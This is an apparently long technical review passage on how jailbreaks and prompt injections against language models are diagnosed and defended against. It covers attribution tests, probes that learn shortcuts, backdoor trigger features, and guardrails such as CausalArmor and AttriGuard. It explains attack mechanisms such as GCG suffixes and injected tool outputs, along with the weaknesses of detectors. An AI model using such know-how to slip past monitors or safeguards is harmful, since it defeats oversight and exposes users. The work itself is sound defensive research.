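The same tests apply inside the model. For example, the suffix knockout tests whether a route is necessary, and LOCA's patches test whether a change is sufficient to restore refusal. Kumar and Ahuja could not explain one of those patches, so a patch can pass a sufficiency test without anyone understanding the cause.

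In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used a harmless backdoor to show how much a feature's ability to detect a trigger can differ from its ability to control the model's response. Their models continue an English prompt in French or German when it contains certain trigger words. The researchers trained SAEs on the models' activations and looked for features that were active on the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They rated the features by F1, which accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect detector.

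Two types of SAE produced features with an F1 of 1.00 for the French trigger in the 8-billion-parameter model. With the first type, ablating the selected features reduced language switching by up to 79 percentage points, and adding a feature to prompts without the trigger produced French up to 89% of the time. With the second type, the highest figures were 6 points and 2%. The best scores did not always come from the same training run. Features from attention and MLP outputs also often detected the trigger reliably, but changing them rarely affected the language, and the features useful for control were in the residual stream.

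Antoun and colleagues call a feature a detector if its F1 is high. They call it a causal handle only if ablating it suppresses the language switch or adding it induces one. Before counting an ablation, they check that the model still switches language at least half the time when the SAE's complete reconstruction replaces the original activations. A poor reconstruction could break the backdoor by itself, and without this check, that effect could be wrongly attributed to the ablated features.

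### Comparing an explanation with random tokens

If deleting the highlighted fifth of a prompt stops a jailbreak, the highlighted text may be what made the attack work, or the attack may fail whenever a fifth of its text is missing. ERASER, a 2020 benchmark, popularized testing text explanations by deleting the highlighted text or keeping only that text, but it used a single deletion method and no statistical test.

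Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, add a comparison with random sets of the same number of tokens. They keep the chosen tokens $r$, delete or replace the rest, and measure how much of the original prediction score $s$ survives:

$$\text{retention}(r) = \frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)},$$

where $x$ is the full input and $\emptyset$ an empty one. If the full input scores 0.78, the chosen words 0.72 and the empty input 0.50, retention is 0.22/0.28 = 0.79. The explanation's win rate is the share of random sets that it beats. A win rate of 50% is chance.

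One study tested attention and gradient explanations for seven LLMs on four English classification tasks. In the deletion test, the explanation did worse than random in 18 of 56 cases, 14 of which were gradient explanations. The lowest win rate was 29.5%, but half of the 18 were between 45% and 50%, so many of these explanations were probably just uninformative.

The result for Llama 3.2 also depended on how Basu and Chakraborty removed the other words. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the attention explanation had a win rate of 86.4% when they deleted those words, but 42.6% when they substituted words from other examples. For Qwen on the same task, the win rates were 77.3% and 77.5%, which is much better evidence for the explanation because the result barely changed with the method.

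The ERASER tests would have missed many of the weak explanations. In a separate comparison on 120 sets of chain-of-thought results, the two frameworks disagreed 53 times, and in 49 of those cases only the ERASER result was positive. Removing text nearly always damages the output, so a raw score can be high no matter which text is chosen.

For three of the models, Basu and Chakraborty also compared the explanations with words that people had marked as important. The overlap was almost uncorrelated with the win rate (below 0.04 in absolute value). At least on this task, then, an explanation that highlights the words a reader would have chosen is no more likely to be faithful.

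An analyst with only one jailbreak should also take into account how few random sets there are. The test's $p$-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random sets that do at least as well}}{1 + \text{number of random sets}}.$$

An explanation that beats 46 of 50 random sets is weaker evidence than its 92% win rate suggests, because $p = 5/51 \approx 0.10$. The random sets should also match the explanation in structure as well as size. An optimized suffix is one continuous string, so a fair control would remove other continuous strings rather than scattered words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) recommends keeping the same amount of the input for each attribution method being compared, because a method that gives most tokens high scores can otherwise look better just by keeping more text.

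### When methods agree

Agreement between methods is most informative when the right answer is known. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that attention weights and attributions based on integrated gradients both shift to the trigger in models with planted triggers. The attribution result is more useful, because the comparison covers heads whose attention visibly drifts to the trigger, which largely guaranteed the attention result.

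On a real jailbreak, two gradient methods may agree because both miss the same interaction between tokens. Agreement between a gradient method and a deletion test is stronger evidence, because they tend to fail for different reasons. When two methods disagree, both may still be right, because they may be explaining different targets.

### Predicting success on unseen attacks

If an explanation holds for jailbreaks in general, it should also work on attack methods that played no part in producing it. Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict from the model's state at the last prompt token whether a jailbreak would succeed. They first tested the probes on new prompts from known attack methods, then held out one method at a time from the ten most successful. The ranges cover three kinds of probe, one linear and two nonlinear:

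| Model | Accuracy on known methods | Mean accuracy on held-out methods |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 0.70–0.77 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.86–0.88 | 0.55–0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.81–0.83 | 0.55–0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.87–0.89 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79–0.81 | 0.41–0.51 |

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the prompt. This is plausible, but the probes may instead have overfitted. Some methods succeed much more often than others, so a probe could do well on known methods by identifying the method and using its success rate. That shortcut would not help with a new method, even if all the attacks worked through the same mechanism. A useful baseline would predict success from the name of the method alone.

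The amount of data may also affect transfer. The dataset for Ministral, where transfer was best, was almost five times as large as the one for Gemma. Dataset size can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen had about twice as much data as Gemma but transferred worse. Ministral also had no explicit safety training, which may have made its jailbreaks more alike.

Accuracies below 0.5 suggest that the probe's threshold may also be wrong for the held-out method. The training data had equal numbers of successes and failures, but a single held-out method may succeed rarely or nearly always. A probe could then rank that method's prompts correctly and still misclassify most of them. Computing AUROC within each held-out method would distinguish a misplaced threshold from poor ranking.

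Kirch and colleagues found some causal support for their probes by using them to alter the models' internal states while the models responded to 100 plain harmful requests. Without intervention, the models complied with 21% of the requests on average. Interventions with a small nonlinear probe raised compliance to 41% or lowered it to 4.8%, while those with a linear probe moved it only to 27.8% or 15.2%. Changing the features the probes found therefore affects compliance, but this does not show that real jailbreaks make the same changes or that each jailbreak method makes different ones. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes cannot detect.

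Activation patching would test more directly than probe transfer whether different kinds of jailbreak share a mechanism. If a patch that restores refusal in one kind also restores it in others, without making the model refuse harmless prompts, the attacks probably share a mechanism, even if the probes transfer poorly.

### What a probe may have learned instead

Other research has found that probes for harmful prompts often learn shortcuts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets as the training prompts. On two unseen collections of harmful requests, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was between 7.5% and 41.7% accurate. They then rewrote harmful requests to be harmless while keeping the sentence structure, and the Llama probe classified only 20.6% of one rewritten set correctly. When they paraphrased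 the same harmless requests to change the structure, accuracy rose to 96.0%. The probe had apparently learned how harmful requests are usually phrased.

A probe can also learn which dataset a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets of attacks and benign prompts. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so recognizing the dataset was often enough to give the right label. A classifier could identify the dataset from SAE features with 96.6% accuracy. On Llama 3.1 8B, a malicious-prompt probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 when the entire test dataset was excluded from training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

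To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compares each feature's weight $w_j$ in the full classifier with its weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ after leaving out dataset $i$:

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}.$$

A value near 1 means that the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is left out. Fomin counts features below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this measure, 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts in Llama, and 44% were in Gemma. Other cutoffs gave shares from 14% to 56%. Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these shortcuts cause the drop on unseen datasets.

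A classifier can pass a test for detecting prompt injections using only length and position, without using the injection's wording. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, studied a model that operates websites. For injections in a page's underlying text or in tool outputs, a classifier using four numbers about length and position had an AUROC of 1.000, while probes on the model's internal state had 0.705 and 0.771. One of the four numbers was the increase in length over the clean version, which is zero for every clean input and positive for every injected one. These results don't show that the probes relied on length.

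The probe separated pages with injections in visible banners from clean pages with an AUROC of 0.998. Li and colleagues then replaced the banner text with gibberish, and the probe separated these pages from clean ones equally well. When they compared malicious banners with gibberish ones, the AUROC was 0.489, about the same as guessing, though with only 20 pairs the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.327 to 0.647. When they compared malicious banners with banners containing harmless instructions, the AUROC was 0.718, so the probe may have responded partly to meaning. Li and colleagues accept that the probe distinguishes clean pages from pages with this attack, but not that it detects malicious content.

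Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, extended this work to six text agents and tried to fix the problem. A baseline that used only conversation position and text length had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard test. They compared each attack with a "clean twin" (the same point in the same conversation, without the injection) and with a harmless notice formatted like the injection. The standard probes flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the harmless notices.

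Adding such cases to the training data removed much of the shortcut, lowering these figures to 17% and 11% and raising the AUROC between attacks and their clean twins from 0.87 to 0.98. But the new probes did not fully transfer to applications missing from the training data. They raised few false alarms there, but at the default threshold they caught only 58% of injections without special formatting, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

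### How to judge a published explanation

1. Turn the explanation into a prediction that could fail, such as "deleting this sentence will make the model refuse". If the evidence consists only of highlighted words or feature labels, treat the explanation as a hypothesis.
2. Check how the researchers measured success. A change in the first output token is weaker evidence than a judge's verdict on the complete answer.
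3. Look for a simple rival explanation. Prompt length, position, dataset and the name of the attack method are good candidates, and a baseline built from them should do clearly worse.
4. Look for both removal and insertion, with random controls of the same size and shape. If removing one part does nothing, check whether the researchers also removed similar parts together.
5. Check whether the same change makes the model refuse harmless prompts or damages its other answers.
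6. Find out whether the test included attack methods and datasets that the researchers had not used to develop the explanation.
7. Accept only as broad a claim as the tests support. A successful deletion on one prompt explains something about that prompt, and a claim about jailbreaks in general needs interventions that work across several attack methods and models.

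## Defenses built on diagnoses of jailbreaks

A correct diagnosis of why a jailbreak succeeds can be useless to a defender, and a defense based on a diagnosis can work for largely unrelated reasons. Researchers derive some defenses from a diagnosis and use diagnoses to explain others that already existed. Sometimes a simpler method with no diagnosis works just as well. To tell these cases apart, researchers need a control that makes a similar change without the diagnosis, and they need to measure how the defense affects ordinary requests.

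### Shrinking the highlighted tokens

Token Highlighter multiplies the embeddings of the highest-scoring quarter of the prompt's tokens by a number β between 0 and 1 before the model answers. Hu and colleagues call this soft removal. They avoided deleting the tokens because earlier work had found that deletion badly damages answers to benign prompts.

The table gives their results for β = 0.3 on Vicuna 7B and β = 0.5 on Llama 2 7B, averaged over six attacks. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 ordinary questions.

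| Defense | Vicuna ASR | Vicuna win rate | Llama 2 ASR | Llama 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | 77.2% | 11.5% | 76.3% |
| Token Highlighter | 14.2% | 69.8% | 1.8% | 74.7% |
| Shrinking random tokens | 55.0% | 74.3% | 3.0% | 77.5% |
| Gradient Cuff, a gradient-based detector | 40.8% | 73.8% | 1.7% | 74.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 35.2% | 48.1% | 1.7% | 51.6% |
| Safety reminder around the request | 42.7% | 68.4% | 0.2% | 50.1% |

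(The paper's text gives Gradient Cuff an ASR of 24.3% on Vicuna, but its results for the six attacks average 40.8%.)

The most informative comparison is with a control that shrinks random tokens. On Llama 2, this simpler baseline did about as well as the defense, achieving most of the reduction in attack success rate (ASR) and keeping a higher win rate. There was little room for improvement, however, because the undefended model already resisted most of the attacks.

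On Vicuna, the gradient ranking clearly helped, but the 41-point gap between Token Highlighter and random shrinking exaggerates its contribution, because Token Highlighter also did more damage to ordinary answers. A milder setting, β = 0.4, had a win rate of 75.1%, close to the random control's, and an ASR of 46.3%. Shrinking half the tokens by the same factor gave a win rate of 73.3% and an ASR of 33.5%. When the damage to ordinary answers was similar, ASR was perhaps 10 to 20 points lower with the ranking than with random shrinking.

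The protection can also disappear abruptly. When β rose from 0.3 to 0.4 on Vicuna, the ASR of AIM, a hand-written persona prompt, went from 5% to 85%. The wording of the affirmative reply mattered much less, as replacing the full sentence with "Here is" changed the average ASR by 0.3 points.

The scores do not quite match what soft removal does. If $f$ is the log-likelihood of the affirmative reply, shrinking the embedding of token $i$ changes it by approximately

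$$f(x_1, \dots, \beta x_i, \dots, x_n) - f(x) \approx -(1-\beta)\, x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f(x).$$

The effect of shrinking a token's embedding depends on the angle between the embedding and the gradient, but Token Highlighter ranks tokens by the length of the gradient alone. If the two are perpendicular, shrinking the embedding has almost no effect. If they point in opposite directions, shrinking it makes the affirmative reply more likely. This approximation is rough for a change as large as β = 0.3, but ranking tokens by $x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f$ would fit the operation better and take no more computation.

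### Weakening the suffix's route

Hijacking suppression follows more directly from a diagnosis. After finding that GCG suffixes depend on attention from the suffix to the chat-template tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues tried to weaken that route during normal use. Nothing in a prompt marks where a suffix begins, so their method treats all of the user's text alike:

1. In every layer and head, consider each user token's contribution to each template token.
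2. Select the 1% of these contributions with the largest attention weights.
3. Multiply the selected contributions by 0.1.

They tested it on 1,500 GCG prompts, about 60% of which succeeded without the defense. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after | Change in AlpacaEval win rate | Change in MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −2.2 points | −1.0 points |
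| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.9 points | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −1.6 points | −0.6 points |

This is good evidence that the diagnosis was useful, especially since the main analysis covered only Gemma2. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had also scaled down a random 1% of the contributions for comparison. Many of the largest weights may belong to heads unrelated to the attack, and Ben-Tov and colleagues expect a better selection rule to improve the results.

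A perplexity filter, which rejects prompts that a language model scores as very improbable, is a simpler way to stop optimized suffixes. In the Token Highlighter experiments, the filter cut the ASR of GCG from 87% to zero on Vicuna and from 50% to zero on Llama 2. It also lowered their win rates by 6.7 and 4.7 points, respectively, so hijacking suppression may harm responses to ordinary requests less, although the two defenses were tested on different models.

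The filter did nothing against the other five attacks, most of which use fluent text. Hijacking suppression would be much more valuable if it worked on those attacks, but Ben-Tov and colleagues tested it only on GCG suffixes. Their diagnosis also makes it easier for attackers to produce suffixes that work on many requests.

### Sharpening attention

Hu and colleagues first used attention slipping to explain why Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM work, although neither method targets it. They then designed attention sharpening to counter attention slipping directly.

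Sharpening divides the model's raw attention scores by a temperature $T$ below 1, which makes large weights larger and small ones smaller. The total attention $A$ on the prompt stays the same. In terms of the original weights $\alpha_i$, the new ones are

$$\alpha'_i = A\,\frac{\alpha_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j \alpha_j^{1/T}}.$$

This formula does not specifically favor the harmful request. In a three-token prompt, for example, the request might have an attention weight of 0.2, the jailbreak text 0.6 and the remaining token 0.2. With $T = 0.5$, squaring the weights and rescaling them gives about 0.09, 0.82 and 0.09. The request loses more than half of its attention, which makes the slipping worse.

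Hu and colleagues expect the model to refuse if sharpening concentrates its attention on the request. If attention concentrates on the jailbreak text instead, they expect the model to lose track of the request and give a harmless answer. Both are plausible, but the explanation is hard to test by counting failed attacks, because it predicts failure whether attention to the request rises or falls. Measuring the attention rate and the kind of answer after sharpening would be more informative.

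They compared three defenses on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using jailbreak prompts that had all succeeded before:

| Defense | Average ASR | Average win rate | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% | None |
| Attention sharpening | 51% | 80.7% | None |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% | One forward and one backward pass |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% | 20 runs instead of one |

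Attention sharpening did no better than Token Highlighter on either average, so its advantage is speed and memory use. The comparison with SmoothLLM is less fair than Hu and colleagues intended. They tuned the other defenses to match attention sharpening's ASR, but SmoothLLM's ASR ended up much lower. A milder setting would presumably have preserved more of SmoothLLM's win rate.

### Repairing the developer's own prompt

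Attribution can also help before any attack arrives. Tang, Pitis and McIlraith, in *Optimizing a Margin of Safety via Prompt Repair for Large Language Models*, a paper from an AAAI 2026 workshop, look for risky sentences in the instructions that a developer gives the model. They write one safe answer $y^\star$ and one violating answer $y$ for a test request, then compute

$$M(x) = \frac{\log p(y^\star \mid x)}{|y^\star|} - \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{|y|},$$

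where the divisors are the lengths of the answers in tokens. A larger margin $M$ means a stronger preference for the safe answer.

The method tests deleting each sentence from the full prompt, one at a time, and separately tests adding each candidate sentence to a minimal prompt. It makes any deletion that raises the margin $M$ by more than 0.2 and any addition that raises $M$ by more than 0.15. It then recomputes $M$ for the edited prompt and keeps the edits only if $M$ has risen by at least 0.1.

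In one example, a user asked for a client's social security digits. A sentence conveying urgency added the most risk, and a sentence about protecting personal information reduced it the most. Another sentence was mildly protective in the full prompt but harmful when added alone, which a single deletion test would have missed.

The repairs raised the margin in all five of the paper's cases, each tested with five new requests. The evidence is preliminary because the model, Llama-3.2-1B, is very small and the margin compares two prepared answers instead of measuring what the model writes. For the privacy example, Tang and colleagues report a rise of 14.41. Under the formula above, this would multiply the ratio of per-token likelihoods by about 1.8 million, so the figure may be a total over all the tokens.

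The diagnosis produced the edits here, but it may not have been necessary. Part of the repair is a sentence stating the policy, which a developer could add without scoring anything. Tang and colleagues did not compare their repairs with adding such a sentence without the diagnosis. They also acknowledge that the procedure ignores how well the prompt does its job, so it could delete a sentence that the developer needs.

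### Skipping suspicious layers

*Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* disrupts attacks by diagnosing which layers to skip. The researchers trained a classifier for each layer to distinguish jailbreaks from benign prompts, and the model skips any layer whose classifier gives a jailbreak probability above 0.7. In a test with 100 jailbreaks and 100 benign prompts, skipping these layers blocked 78 of the jailbreaks and preserved 94 of the benign answers. Skipping only the attention part of these layers blocked 61 and preserved 92.

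The researchers counted an attack as blocked even if the model produced truncated, repetitive or incoherent text instead of refusing. They used a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its safety training removed so that existing safeguards would not affect the result, but this also means that the experiment provides little evidence about restoring refusal.

The researchers claim only that jailbreaks are easy to recognize in the skipped layers, not that those layers cause jailbreaks. But once a classifier has recognized a jailbreak, a developer could have the model refuse the prompt, which would be simpler than skipping layers to damage the answer. If skipping layers affects few benign prompts, refusing would probably affect few as well. The researchers did not compare their defense with this plain detector or with skipping the same number of randomly chosen layers.

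The test jailbreaks also came from the same public collection as the training jailbreaks and included no GCG or PAIR attacks, so the 78% applies to kinds of jailbreak similar to the ones used in training.

### Steering with SAE features

The best-controlled of these defenses is in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026). The method identifies SAE features that change when jailbreak text surrounds a harmful request, then pushes them back toward their values for the request alone.

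To find the features, the researchers compare the tokens of the request with the same tokens inside the jailbreak. For each feature, they average the activation over these tokens and subtract the jailbreak's value from the plain request's. They discard features that differ in over 95% of the pairs, since these probably reflect a shared template. They then use a statistical test to select features that shift consistently in one direction, and rank these by the median shift relative to the spread of the shifts.

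If $S$ is the set of chosen features, $\Delta_k$ the average difference for feature $k$, $v_k$ its direction in the SAE and $c$ a strength that the developer sets, the intervention reduces to

$$h' = h + c \sum_{k \in S} \Delta_k v_k.$$

The sum is the same for every prompt and token, so a developer can compute it once and then run the model without the SAE. The defense is therefore ordinary steering with a fixed vector, and the SAE is needed only to choose that vector.

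Dense steering is a good control for the SAE version because it computes the vector from the average difference in activations, without an SAE. Assogba and colleagues compared the two on four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters. They chose SAE features using 2,020 pairs of prompts from five attack methods that place a request inside a template, then tested the defenses against thirteen methods. These included attacks that rewrite the request completely, and PAIR, which adjusts its prompts based on the defended model's answers. At similar losses in utility, the SAE version was safer than dense steering on all four models, and the gap was especially large for attacks outside the training data.

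Ablations on Llama-3.1-8B show that two steps in the diagnosis improved the trade-off between safety and utility: matching the request's tokens instead of comparing whole prompts, and applying the statistical test. Without either step, the method became safe only by destroying utility. Matching tokens did not fix dense steering, which then stopped getting safer as the steering strength increased.

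None of this required reading feature labels. Effective steering often took tens to hundreds of features, so the result does not support an explanation based on a few named concepts. An SAE with random directions would be another useful control, since earlier tests found that such SAEs can match trained ones at targeted edits.

The models mainly got worse at following instructions. Across models, scores on IFEval, which tests this ability, fell roughly in proportion to the gain in safety, while MMLU scores often barely changed. The paper's utility measure combines these two scores with a fluency rating, but it doesn't count refusals of harmless prompts that resemble attacks.

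Latent adversarial training fine-tunes a model to withstand disturbances to its internal states. It reached higher peak safety on three of the four models without attributing individual attacks, but it used about twice as much training data, and a developer cannot adjust its strength after training.

The method would miss the effect of a suffix. A suffix cannot change the internal states of the request before it, so matching the request's tokens would show no difference. None of the thirteen attacks was an optimized suffix.

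### Choosing attacks for safety training

Developers also use known jailbreaks as training examples and have to choose which ones to include. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies Shapley values to this choice. It assigns credit to whole attack methods instead of prompt tokens, and the target $v(S)$ is how safe a model becomes when the developer builds a defense from the set of attacks $S$.

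An attack's success rate may be a poor guide to how useful it is for defense. On Llama-3-8B, Zhou and colleagues ranked ten categories of attack by success rate and by the benefit of defending with each one alone. Optimized suffixes had the highest success rate, at 62%, but ranked seventh by benefit. Role-play ranked second by benefit, although it never succeeded as an attack. The rank correlation was 0.215, but ten categories are too few for a precise estimate.

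Shapley values account for how attacks combine, but picking the attacks with the highest values can still produce a bad set. Suppose a model learns the same thing from attacks A and B, so using either or both raises safety by 0.6, while adding C always raises it by 0.25. The Shapley values are 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.25 for C. Picking the top two, A and B, raises safety by 0.6, but picking A and C would raise it by 0.85.

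Zhou and colleagues tested this on 90 artificial problems with 20 attacks each, which were small enough for them to score every possible set. The table shows what share of the possible improvement over a random set each method achieved.

| Attacks chosen | Highest exact Shapley values | Adding the best next attack each time | Searching with a learned model of $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.4% | 100.0% | 59.8% |
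| 3 | 61.1% | 85.5% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 67.0% | 83.4% | 74.5% |
| 9 | 69.3% | 82.7% | 84.5% |

Directly optimizing a set of three or more worked better than selecting its members by attribution. Zhou and colleagues built redundant and complementary attacks into the problems, which favors methods that evaluate the whole set, but real attacks probably overlap too.

In the test on a real model, Ministral-3-8B, the researchers put demonstrations built from the chosen attacks into the prompt instead of training the model. With four attacks, direct optimization scored 0.940, compared with 0.861 for the attacks with the highest ASRs, 0.534 for random sets and 0.196 without a defense. They left the Shapley ranking out of this comparison, so the evidence that optimization beats it comes only from the artificial problems.

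Some of the advantage on Ministral is also automatic, because the winning method searched for sets that did well on the same score the researchers then reported. That score is weighted 80% toward resisting attacks and 20% toward answering harmless prompts, so refusing ten percentage points more of the harmless prompts would lower it by only 0.02.

### Probes that need no token-level explanation

A developer can also train a detector on labeled conversations without identifying which words made an attack work. Researchers at Anthropic did this in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a defense against requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads activations from every layer of the protected model as the model processes the conversation. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a separate LLM classifier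 examines it, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block it.

The probe gives every token position a score, but this score estimates how harmful the exchange looks up to that point, not what the token contributed. In training, the researchers averaged the scores over 16 consecutive tokens to get $\bar z_t$, then weighted the errors by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

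The labels apply to whole exchanges, so without these weights, training would penalize the probe for classifying a harmless opening as harmless when harmful content comes later. The weights concentrate training on the positions that look most harmful. Both the averaging and the weights lowered the attack success rate.

People paid to find jailbreaks attacked four versions of the system. In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

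| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

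The version with the probe clearly saves computation, but it is unclear whether it is more secure than the system with two classifiers. Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, and at the two-classifier system's rate they would have found only about 1.7. The version with the probe also refused slightly more real traffic, and the probe alone flagged more benign scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

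We can't rank the probe against soft removal or SAE steering from these results, because the models, attacks and topics differ. But the probe has far better evidence from real use. Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and let people attack the system for an estimated 1,736 hours, while most defenses derived from attribution have been tested only with benchmark prompts on small open models. For a narrow topic with plenty of labeled examples, a developer can evidently build a strong defense without explaining individual jailbreaks.

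## Guardrails that trace the cause of an agent's tool call

Attribution has a clearer target in an agent than in a chatbot. An agent has to write out a tool call before it can send money or delete a file, so a guardrail can score that exact text instead of a guess at how a harmful answer would begin. The inputs also arrive separately, and the software that runs the agent can distinguish the user's trusted request from untrusted emails and web pages.

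Two guardrails from 2026, CausalArmor and AttriGuard, use this separation to work out whether the user's request or some outside text caused a tool call.

### CausalArmor

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, apply leave-one-out to tool calls. Their guardrail runs only when the agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or writing a file. If $Y$ is the proposed call, $|Y|$ its length in tokens and $C$ everything the agent has read, the influence of a part $X$ is

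$$\bar\Delta_X = \frac{\log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)}{|Y|}.$$

CausalArmor computes this for the user's request $U$ and for each untrusted span $S$, where a span is one complete tool result. It flags every span for which

$$\bar\Delta_S > \bar\Delta_U - \tau.$$

At the default threshold, $\tau = 0$, the guardrail flags a span that supports the call more than the user's request does. Dividing by length makes no difference at this setting, because both sides have the same divisor. Raising $\tau$ makes the guardrail flag more spans.

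The guardrail then works as follows:

1. A smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, computes the probabilities, because many commercial services do not provide them. For $n$ spans it scores $n + 2$ versions of the context in one batch.
2. If CausalArmor flags a span, another LLM rewrites it to remove instructions and keep the facts that the user's request needs.
3. CausalArmor replaces the agent's own reasoning after that span with a placeholder, since the agent may already have made the injected instruction part of its plan.
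4. The agent chooses its action again, and CausalArmor executes the new action without a second check.

Step 3 has a measurable effect. Without it, the average ASR rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

The scores describe what would change the smaller model's probabilities, which may differ from what would change the agent's. Kim and colleagues checked this indirectly by trying several scoring models with a Gemini-3-Pro agent. Models with more than 8 billion parameters caught most injections, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all.

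The main tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do banking, travel and office tasks while some of the data contains injections. The table gives the highest ASR among three styles of injection and the time taken on benign tasks relative to the undefended agent.

| Agent | ASR, undefended | ASR, CausalArmor | Benign tasks completed, undefended | Benign tasks completed, CausalArmor | Time |
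|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 32.5% | 0.6% | 53.6% | 56.3% | 1.30× |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 19.0% | 0.5% | 89.4% | 82.5% | 1.27× |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 8.9% | 0.1% | 92.8% | 86.6% | 1.22× |

With CausalArmor, the two stronger agents' completion rates on benign tasks were 6 to 7 percentage points lower than without a defense, though Kim and colleagues describe the performance as close to the undefended agent's. The comparison with PromptArmor, which cleans every tool result, is a better argument for CausalArmor. PromptArmor was about as secure, but the agents completed only 41.2%, 74.2% and 77.3% of the benign tasks and took about twice as long as without a defense. Using attribution to decide when to clean therefore seems to preserve much of the agents' usefulness.

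CausalArmor also did well on DoomArena, where an attacking LLM reads a shop assistant's conversation with a customer and rewrites the product database based on it. The attack success rate fell from 88.9% to 3.7%, while benign task success fell from 73.6% to 71.0%. But the attacker can delete information that the task requires, so the agent often can't finish its work even when the attack is stopped.

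Kim and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the chance that an attack succeeds within $T$ steps when $M$ malicious actions are available:

$$P(\text{success}) \le T \cdot M \cdot e^{-(\beta + \gamma)}.$$

Here $\beta$ is how strongly the agent prefers the user's action once the untrusted text is gone, and $\gamma$ is the further advantage that the cleaned text gives that action. With 10 steps and 5 malicious actions, the bound is uninformative unless $\beta + \gamma$ is above 3.9, and the sum must reach 8.5 to bring the bound below 1%. Kim and colleagues assume that both numbers are positive and support this with task success and attribution scores, but do not measure either number. Since $\gamma > 0$ more or less means that the cleaning works, the bound adds little to the experiments.

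### AttriGuard

Deleting an email removes its facts as well as any commands in it. He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, a paper at the USENIX Security conference, try to remove only the commands. They define the control effect of the outside text on a call $c$ as

$$CE(c) = \log p(c) - \log p^{(0)}(c),$$

where $p^{(0)}(c)$ is the probability of the call if the text still supplied its facts but could no longer steer the agent. No one can construct such a text perfectly, so AttriGuard uses an approximation:

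1. An LLM rewrites each new tool result. It turns structured data into prose and direct orders into third-person statements, so "Send the file to Ann" might become "The text says that the file should go to Ann". A stricter setting also weakens the reasons given for an action.
2. The agent chooses its next action a second time, with the same past actions but the rewritten results. Fixing the past actions stops the two runs from drifting apart for unrelated reasons.
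3. AttriGuard looks for each proposed call in the second run. It blocks the call if the second run does not use the same function, and allows it if the function and arguments are the same. If only the arguments differ, an LLM judge decides whether the call still fits the user's task.
4. A blocked call returns an empty result and a warning to continue with the user's task.

The agent could act on the rewritten text, but rewriting loses details. With GPT-4.1-mini, acting on the rewritten text lowered benign task success from 70.6% to 61.8%.

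On AgentDojo, AttriGuard reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to approximately zero for four models and four kinds of injection. Benign task success fell from 59.8% to 54.4% on Llama 3.3 70B but rose from 57.6% to 67.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, possibly because AttriGuard also prompts the agent to make independent calls together. The average time per task roughly tripled, from 11.5 to 32.4 seconds on Gemini and from 14.2 to 41.2 on Llama. CaMeL, a system that plans its actions before reading any outside text, also had an ASR of zero, but it completed only 38.0% and 37.0% of benign tasks and was much slower.

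False alarms accumulate on long tasks because every legitimate call has to reappear in the second run. Llama's success on travel tasks, which take up to 18 calls, fell by about 20%.

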